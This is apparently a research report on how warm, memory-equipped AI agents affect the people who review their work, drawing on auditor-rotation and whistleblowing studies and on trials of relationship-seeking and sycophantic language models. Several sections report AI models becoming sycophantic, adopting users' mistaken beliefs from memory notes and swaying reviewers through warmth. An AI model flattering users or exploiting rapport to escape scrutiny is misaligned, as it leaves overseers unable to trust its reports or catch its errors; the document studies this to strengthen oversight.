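Bamber and Iyer also found that more experienced auditors and those who identified strongly with their profession were less likely to give way. The result for experience suggests that familiarity doesn't inevitably wear down judgement, although experience in the profession is different from years with one client. *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience on Auditor Judgments*, a thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, is based on the idea that professional identity protects auditors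 only when it is at the front of their minds. Someone who reviews an agent's work between meetings has no comparable professional identity, and most companies have never told their staff that reviewing an agent is a job with its own standards.

Closeness may not always be harmful, either. *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting* (Herda and Lavelle, 2015) distinguishes identifying with a client from being committed to one, and reports that the two have opposite effects on objectivity. A questionnaire that asked only whether people felt close to a client or an AI agent could mix the two and find no effect.

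### Whether long acquaintance lowers audit quality

Most of the evidence on audit firms suggests that familiarity does not seriously weaken audits, because companies with long-serving auditors do not have worse accounts. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared American companies whose auditors had served for two or three years, four to eight years, or nine years and more. It judged quality partly from accruals, the adjustments for income and costs not yet received or paid in cash, because managers can use these to flatter the results. Compared with the middle group, reports were of lower quality where the auditors were newest and no worse where they had served longest. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's service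 and did not increase after many years.

The usual explanation is that a new auditor does not yet know the business. Richard Hatfield of the University of Alabama told Treasury & Risk that learning it takes two to three years. On that estimate, a firm that serves for the EU's standard ten years spends 20% to 30% of that time learning. Hatfield accepted that familiarity grows over time but saw little to gain from changing the whole firm when the partner already rotates. In its own documents, the ethics board IESBA weighs the risk that long-serving auditors become too familiar with a client's people and interests against the knowledge and experience they gain.

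These findings are weaker evidence against the familiarity threat than they first appear, for two reasons. First, companies do not change auditors at random. A company in trouble may fall out with its auditor and hire a new one, whose first years then look bad because of the company's problems. Auditors also tend to drop risky clients, so the relationships that last are disproportionately with well-run companies. Second, the findings are based on the tenure of the audit firm, but a familiarity effect should show up in the tenure of the individual auditor. In the United States, professional rules required partners to rotate even before Sarbanes-Oxley, so a firm could keep a client for 20 years while the people who knew the finance director changed several times.

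Carey and Simnett tested this in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (2006), using Australian companies from 1995, before rotation was compulsory there. Partners who had served for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. Clients dislike such warnings, and the decision to issue one depends heavily on judgement, so misplaced sympathy could influence it. There was also some evidence that companies with long-serving partners more often narrowly reached earnings targets. But unusual accruals, the measure that most studies of audit firms use, were no more common.

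American results on partner rotation are also mixed. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2020), Huan Kuang, Robert Whited and colleagues compared the years just before and after compulsory partner changes, and their results weaken the case for rotation. However, Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans found in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017) that companies discovered and announced more errors in earlier accounts after a new partner took over, although the rate of new misstatements didn't change. This suggests that new partners find errors their predecessors missed, but it doesn't show that affection was the cause, because anyone who reads the same accounts for five years may stop noticing some errors.

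The audit studies show little sign that long relationships make audits worse overall, probably because what auditors learn about a client offsets whatever scrutiny they lose. The signs of harm appear when an individual has to make an unwelcome judgement or recheck something that colleagues have already accepted.

### Reporting someone close

A reviewer who notices an error still has to decide whether to report it. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, examined how closeness affects that decision. They describe reporting as a conflict between fairness, which requires treating everyone the same, and loyalty, which requires favoring one's own side.

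In three of their five studies, people recruited online considered seven offences, ranging from taking a dollar out of a restaurant's tip jar to a fatal stabbing. They rated how likely they would be to report each offender, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), if that person were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a close relative.

| Study | Stranger | Acquaintance | Close friend | Family member |
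|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (83 people) | 5.32 | 5.02 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| 2a (142 people) | 5.42 | 5.16 | 4.31 | 4.00 |
| 2b (151 people) | 5.23 | 4.89 | 4.09 | 3.74 |

Willingness to report fell at every step towards greater closeness. Most of the fall came between acquaintance and close friend, while the difference between a stranger and an acquaintance was only about 0.3 points. Loyalty should therefore have little effect on reporting if an AI colleague is like an acquaintance, but the effect could be substantial if it has become a friend. However, every participant rated all four relationships, which made the comparison obvious and may have exaggerated the differences.

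In studies 2a and 2b, participants first wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. In study 2a, average willingness to report was 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays. The gap was almost 0.9 points for reporting a family member. For reporting a stranger, it was about 0.1 points and could easily have been chance. Study 2b found a smaller overall difference, with a similar but less certain pattern across relationships. Since the researchers assigned the essays at random, these studies show that thinking about loyalty can itself reduce people's stated willingness to report.

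In the third study, 135 people recalled a real decision either to report someone they knew for doing something morally wrong or not to. On a ten-point scale, those who had reported the person rated fairness as a much stronger influence than loyalty (7.98 against 4.72), while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty much higher than fairness (7.55 against 4.51). Those who kept quiet may have cited loyalty in hindsight because it is a more respectable reason than fear or laziness.

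The final study is the closest to reviewing an agent's output, because it concerned poor work rather than crime. The 157 participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. Each wrote an essay on either fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then saw a typing task that a previous worker had apparently done badly. They rated whether that worker had broken the rules and whether the researchers should block the worker from future studies. The loyalty essay made people more lenient, even though they didn't know the worker. Their ratings averaged 3.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.36 after the fairness essay. Companies that introduce an agent as "part of the team" make a similar appeal to solidarity, although nobody in this study had to report a machine.

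Loyalty can also encourage people to report errors. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting reporting as loyalty to a larger group, and van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that would-be whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalties. A reviewer who hesitates to criticise an agent in front of the team might find it easier after thinking of the customers who will receive the wrong invoice. People may underestimate the influence of such feelings. In a later survey by Dungan, Young and Waytz, summarised in Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, participants expected organisational factors to matter much more than they did, and underrated loyalty and concern for others. A company should therefore not rely heavily on what its staff say about whether fondness for an agent would stop them reporting its errors.

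### What carries over to an AI colleague

Several of the pressures on human reviewers have no direct equivalent with an AI agent. An agent has no job to lose if the reviewer reports it, it can't return a favour by overlooking the reviewer's own mistakes, and it doesn't pay the reviewer's fees. Loyalty to an agent should therefore be weaker than loyalty to a person the reviewer likes equally well, and the figures on friends and relatives are best read as an upper limit.

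But someone who does have a career often has a stake in the agent. Reporting its errors can embarrass the manager who campaigned to bring it in or the colleague who spent weeks setting it up. Reviewers may also stay quiet out of self-interest, because they will have more work if the agent loses its permissions. Neither motive depends on the agent's warmth, and a short experiment would not capture either.

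Familiarity carries over to AI agents most easily because it doesn't have to be mutual. Reviewers who work every day with an agent that keeps the same name and manner have far more contact with it than an auditor has with a finance director. The ethics code treats a change in a client's senior management as reducing the familiarity threat, since the auditor has to deal with someone new. Agents are worse in this respect, because a supplier can replace the model and keep the persona, and reviewers may not feel that they are dealing with something new. They keep the familiarity, but what they had learned about the agent's weak points may no longer apply.

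### Rotating the reviewers

A company could rotate the people who review an agent's work, as audit firms rotate partners, and assign new reviewers every few months. A new reviewer has no bond with the agent and no habit of skimming its reports. The American finding that new partners uncover old errors suggests that rotation would help most with mistakes that everyone else has stopped noticing. Managers would also learn how well the earlier reviewers had been doing.

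Rotating reviewers means losing some of what they have learned about an agent. A reviewer who has worked with one for months may know which tasks it does badly, and so where to look. If learning this takes a month, the reviewer in charge is still learning a third of the time when reviewers change every three months, and a twelfth of the time when they change once a year. An agent's habits are probably quicker to learn than a multinational's accounts, so rotation could be more frequent than in auditing. In a small team, however, only one person may be able to judge the work. The ethics code addresses a similar problem. Where a firm has too few qualified people, a regulator may exempt it from rotation and require something else, such as regular external reviews.

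Less demanding measures could preserve most of the knowledge. EU rules require audit firms to rotate senior staff gradually, person by person rather than as a whole team, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. A company could likewise replace one of an agent's two reviewers at a time. The ethics code also suggests having someone outside the audit team review an individual's work. For an agent, an outsider could recheck a random sample of the outputs the regular reviewer has approved. This would take a few hours a month and give a direct count of missed errors.

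Rotating reviewers helps only with attachment that takes time to form. If a friendly manner wins people over in the first conversation, each new reviewer will be won over too, and the company will lose the previous reviewers' experience without reducing attachment.

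## Four weeks of conversation with a relationship-seeking AI

Most experiments end within an hour, too soon to show whether attachment to an AI builds up over weeks. One exception is an older month-long study by Bickmore and Picard. According to *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), it showed that when a computer agent deliberately builds a relationship with people, this can affect how much they like it, trust it and are willing to keep talking to it. The closest thing to a controlled test with a modern language model is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which randomly gave people a warmer or colder version of the same AI and followed them for four weeks.

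### One model, five manners

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through the model layer by layer. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. The altered model replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with h + λv, where v is the steering vector and λ sets the strength and direction of the change. At λ = +1 the model is at its most sociable, at −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as usual.

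The researchers used five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with steering multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They steered the model instead of giving it written instructions such as "be friendly" because a participant can undo an instruction by asking the AI to act more like a tool. When the researchers simulated such requests, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

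The relationship-seeking AI has a friendly tone, uses humour, simulates emotion, claims lived experience, and increasingly "confides" in the user. The trial tests these traits together, so it cannot show which of them matter.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final session. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Participants rated the AI after each conversation and answered questions about attachment on Fridays. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

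### What the warm versions changed

The table gives differences in percentage points on 0-to-100 scales. The first column of results compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones and leaves out the unsteered model, so a company choosing between a friendly agent and an ordinary one might well see smaller differences.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Personal minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
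| Likeable | +7.40 | +2.08 |
| Engaging | +5.44 | +0.55 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 | +1.90 (not significant) |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Self-disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 |

Separation distress here means agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Unlike McAllister's item about a sense of loss, it concerns only the person's own feelings, so it suits software better. On this measure, a sociable manner clearly produced some attachment.

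Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking and were lower at the highest setting. Commercial models may already be near the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at a multiplier of 0.27.

The appeal of the warm versions also faded. After the first conversation, participants found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions and half from people coming to like the cold ones. A single-session study will therefore exaggerate how much people enjoy a friendly persona, and people can come to like a curt agent more simply because they get used to it.

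Attachment followed a different course. Separation distress rose by nearly two points a week with every version of the AI, and slightly faster with the warm ones. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" the AI more while "liking" it less, and 23.4% of participants fitted that pattern. But most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when the conversations were about to end for good. A worker who expects an agent to be there next month has no such reason for distress, so a mid-deployment survey could miss the attachment entirely.

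The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour, by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down and offering them the chance to say goodbye to the AI. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After a month of conversations, 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% after a single conversation. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials, so the month of contact may not account for the whole gap. Warm versions of the AI did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, although moderately warm ones got the most. The behavioural evidence that warmth causes attachment is therefore weaker than the evidence from people's own reports.

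### Reliance without a gain in helpfulness

The most interesting result for oversight is that people relied more on the warm versions without finding them more helpful, which is the pattern affective trust would produce.

The difference between the effects on reliance and helpfulness is less clear than it looks. The margin of error for helpfulness runs from −1.85 to +2.29 points, so the warm versions could have raised helpfulness by almost as much as they raised reliance. Two effects may not reliably differ even when only one is statistically significant. The reliance result is also among the weaker ones in the trial, with a p-value of 0.033, while several others were below 0.001.

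The reliance score also combines answers to two questions. The first was whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, and the second was whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Only the second measures reliance in the sense of acting on an agent's output. Someone who enjoys the AI's company but ignores its advice could score high on the first. Answers to the two correlated at 0.69, which was enough for the researchers to pool them, but the pooled score cannot show how much of the 2.71 points comes from people who acted on the AI's output.

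People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed policy, yet rated it 4.3 points less helpful, and the gap in reliance widened over the month. This difference between topics seems to be stronger evidence, but people may also have relied on the AI more because a conversation about a difficult boss produces advice they can act on, while a debate about policy mostly doesn't. This explanation does not affect the comparison between warm and cold versions, because the researchers assigned topics at random within each.

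A more serious problem is that steering the model towards relationships also made it more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of multipliers than participants experienced. People may have acted on the warm AI's advice more often because it recommended what they already wanted to do, not because they felt affection for it.

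These findings don't establish whether the extra reliance was overreliance, because Kirk and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice or record whether participants noticed any. They did run weekly tasks in which the AI discussed moral dilemmas with participants, or whether they should donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, but kept the results for a separate paper. Those results should show whether a warm manner gives an AI more influence over decisions. The trial is good evidence that a relationship-seeking persona creates attachment, but only suggestive evidence that it increases reliance.

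### Memory and remembered rapport

An agent that remembers earlier conversations can seem attentive in a way a friendly stranger can't, so we might expect memory to strengthen affective trust.

Kirk and colleagues found little sign of this. Half of their participants talked to an AI that received summaries of all their earlier conversations, with instructions to use them. After a month, memory had made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI. It did slightly change what they took the AI to be. Memory shifted their ratings 3 points away from "tool" and towards "friend", compared with 14 points for a warm manner, and raised their ratings of how conscious the AI seemed by 4.5 points.

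*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the effect of an AI's memory more directly. The researchers had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI remembered previous sessions, a second group's had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and the third group's started afresh each day. People felt closer to the AI with each session and rated it as more competent, but neither trend depended on whether it remembered them. Average closeness in the three groups differed by no more than 0.06 points.

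These findings suggest that repeated contact causes most of the effect that people attribute to memory. They also help show when the effect occurs. The feeling of being understood fell over the month in the British trial, whereas closeness rose over these five days. The two results are compatible because the British researchers first asked about attachment at the end of the first week, after the five-day study would have ended. Closeness may grow quickly in the first few days and then level off or decline.

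Akbulut and colleagues also came closer than the British trial to measuring overreliance. After the last session, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip, believing they would earn ten cents for each plausible one. An AI assistant offered twenty suggestions, ten of which were impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. People whose AI had remembered them accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. They accepted about half a plausible suggestion more on average, but this came from an exploratory analysis with no correction for multiple comparisons.

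The result is reassuring, but the task was a weak test of vigilance. Participants knew they could copy as many suggestions as they liked without penalty, so even someone who spotted an impossible use had little reason to leave it out. The suggestions also came from a prepared list in a separate window, not from conversation with the AI that participants had spent five days getting to know. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) likewise detected no change in reliance when an assistant tailored its explanations to people's jobs and hobbies in a single session.

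Some evidence points the other way. In *Not Forgotten* (2026), 43 people tried a humanoid robot head with and without memory of personal episodes, and rated the version with memory higher on warmth and trust. The difference is easy to notice when people try both versions, whereas participants in the larger trials had only one AI. Even so, only 27 of the 43 preferred the robot with memory overall, a majority that could easily have arisen by chance.

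Memory may matter more for competence-based trust. When students lost trust in the AI well-being coach described in *GROW* (2026), they complained about a lack of follow-through and specific advice, not a lack of care. *GROW* concludes that continuity signalled reliability to these students more strongly than expressive language did. This fits the workplace well, where an agent that remembers the finance team's preferred report format saves somebody ten minutes a week and gives the team a sound reason to value it, independent of rapport.

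### When memory makes an agent agree with its users

Memory can weaken oversight without affecting anyone's feelings, because it can change the agent's answers. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 American students. They asked five models for personal advice with and without this material, and measured how often the answers were overly agreeable. A short memory profile of the student raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed with full conversations but not with profiles, and GPT-5.1's did not change significantly with either. Memory therefore commonly makes models more agreeable, but not in every case.

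In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied questions that have a correct answer. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question that it would get wrong if it relied on that belief. In some runs the model received the whole earlier conversation, and in others only the notes taken by one of three commercial memory systems. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 adopted the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly without the conversation.

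| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The note-taking seems to be the main cause. A memory system condenses a conversation into a few short facts, and tends to keep what the user believes and discard the assistant's objections. The model later reads the mistake as an established fact about the user. The effect on scientific questions was small, so an agent with notes is unlikely to misstate the boiling point of water to please its team. But much office work is closer to the moral questions, because it involves judgements such as whether a discount is fair or a customer's complaint is justified.

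Suppose a manager wrongly tells an agent in March that a certain supplier never needs a second approval, and the agent saves this as a note. In April the agent passes that supplier's invoices without a second approval. The manager may read every line of the April report and still miss the error, because it matches what the manager already believes. If the manager's trust in the agent then rose, it would look like a response to consistently good work.

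In the same research, having the simulated user admit the mistake during the original conversation reduced the rate with Mem0 on moral questions from 42.1% to 6.9%. Accurate notes often led models to correct answers they had first got wrong. In a related set of more than 80,000 trials, summarised in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Prasad found that the length of a conversation mattered much less than whether it leaned towards agreement or correction. A long relationship therefore need not make an agent more compliant if people keep correcting the agent and say plainly when they were wrong themselves. Checking an agent's work includes reading its stored notes, which Claude Tag allows anyone in a channel to do.

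However, people stop correcting an agent when their corrections make no difference. Nine users of the AI companion in *PAIR* (2026) said their corrections did not last or that they had eventually stopped making them, while six said it had incorporated their feedback. An agent that forgets corrections can thus discourage people from reporting problems, even if they feel no affection for it, and one that reliably remembers corrections would encourage people to speak up.

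### From personal conversations to work

The British participants spent between 100 and 200 minutes with their AI over the month. Someone who works alongside an agent could exceed that in a couple of days, and nobody knows whether that much more contact would strengthen or weaken attachment. The conversations also produced no work, so participants never had to decide whether to send an AI's figures to a client or learned a week later that the figures were wrong. At work, such discoveries should give competence-based trust much more influence than it had in this study.

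The policy debates resemble office conversation more closely than the personal conversations do, although the AI argued for one side, which a colleague preparing a report should not do. Participants found the cold versions more helpful in these debates than in personal conversations, so a formal manner may do little to make an agent seem less helpful when the subject is impersonal. But work is not always impersonal. An agent that is available at eleven at night and already knows about a deadline is a convenient listener for someone worried about it. In the British trial, personal topics raised reliance three times as much as a warm persona did. If that carries over to work, what people talk about with an agent could affect their reliance on it more than the manner its maker gives it.

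People may also bring habits from their personal use of AI to work. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to chat once a week with a generic bot. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. The study measured people's sense of companionship but not their trust in the bot's work. In the British trial, people who were already heavy users of AI scored 11 points higher on reliance than those who had rarely or never used it, a difference about four times the effect of a warm persona. That difference may come from the kind of person who uses AI heavily rather than from the heavy use itself. Either way, some staff may still treat an AI agent like a friend even if their company removes its warm persona.

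## Warm and neutral assistants that give wrong or contested advice

In the month-long British trial, people relied slightly more on the warm versions of an AI, but the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so the extra reliance may have done no harm. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people a chatbot designed to be wrong half the time. They made it warm for some people and neutral for others, and logged what people looked up before accepting or rejecting its answers.

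### A quiz with an unreliable chatbot

The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions on which online sources conflict. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, showed each participant right answers to three questions, chosen at random, and wrong answers to the other three. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito.

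Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click through to Google or consult any other source, including another AI. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' reports of what they checked.

The warm chatbot began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. The researchers had it reword the neutral chatbot's answers, so both versions made the same mistakes. Participants rated the warm version 5.66 for warmth on a seven-point scale and the neutral version 4.78, so even the neutral version scored above the midpoint. The experiment therefore compared a fairly friendly chatbot with an even warmer one, and comparing the warm version with a curt chatbot might have produced a bigger contrast.

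### What the warm tone changed

Yazan and colleagues estimated how warmth changed the odds of an outcome, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2 means warmth doubled the odds, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference. The coefficient is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio.

| Outcome | Coefficient for warmth | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
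| Agreed with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.1 | .030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 0.66 | 1.9 | .057 |
| Agreed with any answer | 0.47 | 1.6 | .077 |
| Chose the correct option when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | .347 |
| Opened a non-AI website | −0.59 | 0.6 | .502 |
| Opened another AI source | 0.24 | 1.3 | .751 |

The model's figures imply that a typical participant would accept a wrong answer about 35% of the time from the neutral chatbot and 53% of the time from the warm one. The difference is large, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9.

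Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect of warmth was significant only for wrong answers, but the coefficient for right answers was almost as large. The two differ by only 0.06, far less than their standard errors of 0.33 and 0.35. They suggest that people become unsure when a wrong answer conflicts with what they find elsewhere, and that a friendly tone then persuades them to accept the chatbot's answer. Warmth may instead make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Even that is uncertain, because the effect across all answers was not significant.

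A general tendency to agree would still matter for oversight. If an agent is right 95% of the time, people who agree with it more will be right more often, but they will also let through more of its errors, which reviewers are there to catch.

People accepted more wrong answers from the warm chatbot but were not significantly less accurate. Some of those swayed by the warm tone would probably have made a mistake anyway, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong ones. One of the "wrong" answers was also arguable. The question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and the chatbot's answer was 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. Yazan and colleagues counted only France's recognition in 2009 as correct, but concede that the answer depends on the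 wording.

The statistical model compares people who opened similar numbers of pages, so the extra agreement does not seem to come from less checking. If the effect is real, it weakens oversight at a later step, when people have looked at the evidence and still side with the friendly chatbot. The experiment can't rule out an effect on checking as well, because its estimate is so imprecise that warmth could have cut the odds of opening non-AI websites by nine-tenths or tripled them.

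The analysis may also miss any effect that warmth had through trust, which is the effect of most interest here. It controls for how much participants trust chatbots, which they reported only after the quiz. If the warm tone raised that trust and so made them agree more, the coefficient for warmth would exclude the increase. The researchers did not measure affective trust in the chatbot itself. When asked how they had decided what to believe, only seven participants mentioned its friendliness, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. One complained that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

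### Trust and the habit of checking

People's general trust in AI chatbots predicted how much they checked the advice far better than the chatbot's tone did. Each extra standard deviation of trust, a little over one point on a seven-point scale, reduced the odds of opening a non-AI website by more than 90% (a coefficient of −2.72). People with high trust also used other AI sources less, but they asked the original chatbot more follow-up questions, in effect checking its claims with the same source that made them.

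The timing of the trust questions also matters here, because someone who looked everything up would have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong and might then have reported lower trust. Checking could therefore have lowered trust, which would explain some of the association. Even so, checking looked more like a personal habit than a response to the particular question being answered, since 82 of the 199 participants opened non-AI websites for all six questions and 63 opened them for none. A company that wants to know who will catch an agent's errors may learn more from how its staff already work than from the agent's persona.

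Checking other sources did not reliably make people more accurate. The number of non-AI websites they opened had no detectable relationship with their accuracy, perhaps because websites disagree on the questions asked. People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way to verify answers. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used more AI sources than usual, so the benefit may come from being the sort of person who seeks a second AI opinion. For oversight at work, a log showing that a reviewer opened the relevant files is weak evidence that the reviewer would have noticed a mistake in them.

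The sample is probably unrepresentative. Most people who started the survey quit at the introduction, which asked them to install the browser extension. Those who stayed knew that the researchers could see which pages they opened, so they may have checked more than they usually would.

### An assistant that argues with experts

Much of what an agent produces at work is advice that informed people can disagree about. Yazan and colleagues tested this kind of advice in *Personalized to Persuade*, with 407 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

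They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared arguments with everyone. With half the participants it was warm, using emojis and praise such as "Great question". Separately, with half of all participants, it explained its points through the person's job, studies or hobbies. Participants then decided again.

Participants' confidence in the experts fell most, by 11.5 points, when the assistant was neutral and did not tailor its explanations. It fell by 4.0 points with warmth alone, 4.4 with tailoring alone, and 8.2 with both. Warmth made the assistant less persuasive only when the explanations were not tailored, and it made no significant difference on average across all participants.

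Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations but tested none of them. Praise may have looked like an attempt to win people over, and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. In a decision about flood risk, people may also prefer an adviser who seems cold but capable.

Participants changed their decisions far more than these differences would suggest. In every group, between 38% and 44% of all participants moved from approving the budget to rejecting it. Among those who had first approved it, 57% changed their minds, compared with 9.5% of those who had first rejected it. Even a neutral assistant that knew nothing about the user was enough to turn most people who had first agreed with the experts against the experts' recommendation. No group reconsidered the budget without an assistant or read the same arguments from a person, so the study can't separate the AI's influence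 from the effect of hearing the other side.

Participants who said they were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" had less of one kind of trust in the assistant but followed its advice more. In the quiz, however, people who were familiar with the same terms did better when the chatbot was wrong. Training staff in how AI works may help them spot false facts without making them harder to persuade.

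### What the trust scales measured

Yazan and colleagues measured "competent trust" and "emotional trust" after the conversation. Only competent trust significantly predicted rejection of the budget (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = .040, compared with 0.11, p = .243, for emotional trust). This seems reassuring, because it suggests that people follow an AI for its ability and not because it makes them feel good.

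The questionnaire doesn't support that reading. It measures competent trust with three statements: the assistant gives unbiased information, is honest, and has integrity. None of them concerns skill or a record of good work, so they measure something closer to belief in the assistant's good character. The three statements for emotional trust are that the person feels secure, comfortable, and content about relying on the assistant. Someone could agree with all three because the assistant seems accurate, without liking it.

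The two scores were also closely related, with a correlation of nearly 0.8, so their effects are hard to separate. The coefficient for emotional trust was smaller, but the study doesn't show that the two coefficients differ. It also doesn't show whether trust came before following the advice, since people who had just followed it had a reason to describe the assistant as honest. The finding that neither warmth nor tailoring changed either score is more solid. The median session lasted twelve minutes, and praise and emojis over that time did not produce affective trust that these scales could detect.

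### Why the two experiments may differ

The quiz results suggest that warmth makes people more likely to accept wrong answers, while the flood-barrier experiment found no effect of warmth on decisions. Yazan and colleagues think uncertainty explains the difference. In the quiz, people had to choose between conflicting sources, and a correct answer existed. In the flood-barrier experiment, there was no correct answer and nothing to look up, and a bad decision had no personal consequences, so people may not have felt unsure enough for a friendly tone to matter.

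The assistant's role may also matter. The quiz chatbot answered a question, while the Harborview assistant argued a case, and praise from someone who is arguing a case can look like salesmanship. An AI colleague both reports facts it has looked up and defends its own work when a reviewer questions a figure. If the role does explain the difference, a warm manner would make the colleague's routine reports more convincing and its defense of its own work less convincing.

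But the results may not conflict. Among people in the flood-barrier experiment who had first approved the budget, 57.0% of those with a warm assistant changed their minds, against 57.1% of those with a neutral one. With about 150 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 11 percentage points in either direction. The quiz result is also consistent with an increase of only a few points. A small effect of warmth would therefore fit both experiments. So would no effect, if the quiz result was due to chance, which is a real possibility because the researchers tested warmth against many outcomes.

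### Emojis and a teammate called Pixie

In both experiments, people consulted an assistant for a few minutes and never learned how often it was right. In *Human or machine?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, Bailey (2025) gave participants an AI teammate and told them after every round whether it had been correct. Participants had to work out where in the world a picture had been taken, with scripted suggestions from the AI and a supposed human teammate. The AI was right 90% of the time for some participants and 60% for others, while the supposed human was right 30% of the time.

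In the first study, the AI either gave its answers in plain technical language or introduced itself as "Pixie", said it was excited to join the team and wrote in a warm, human style. After each of 30 rounds, participants rated which teammate had influenced them more, on a scale from 0 (entirely the human) to 100 (entirely the AI).

| Measure | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time | Fall |
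|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of the plain AI | 76.8 | 61.5 | 15.3 |
| Influence of Pixie | 68.8 | 65.2 | 3.6 |
| Participants' correct answers, plain AI | 73% | 46% | 27 points |
| Participants' correct answers, Pixie | 69% | 54% | 15 points |

The plain AI lost much of its influence when it was unreliable, but Pixie lost very little. In Lee and See's terms, people's response to Pixie had poor resolution. Bailey concludes that human-like features reduce how much trust an AI loses when it performs poorly, but the influence ratings don't fully support this. When both AIs were unreliable, Pixie's influence was not significantly higher than the plain AI's (p = .73). Much of the difference between their losses comes from the reliable versions, where Pixie had less influence than the plain AI.

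The intelligence ratings are better evidence that a warm manner softens the penalty for errors. Participants rated the plain AI as much less intelligent when it was right 60% of the time than when it was right 90% of the time, but rated Pixie about the same in both cases. At 60% accuracy, they rated Pixie as significantly more intelligent than the plain AI. They had seen the correct answer after every round, so Pixie's warm manner seems to have affected how they judged a track record they could check. Warmth also affected perceived competence when researchers tried to change affective trust in colleagues and chatbots.

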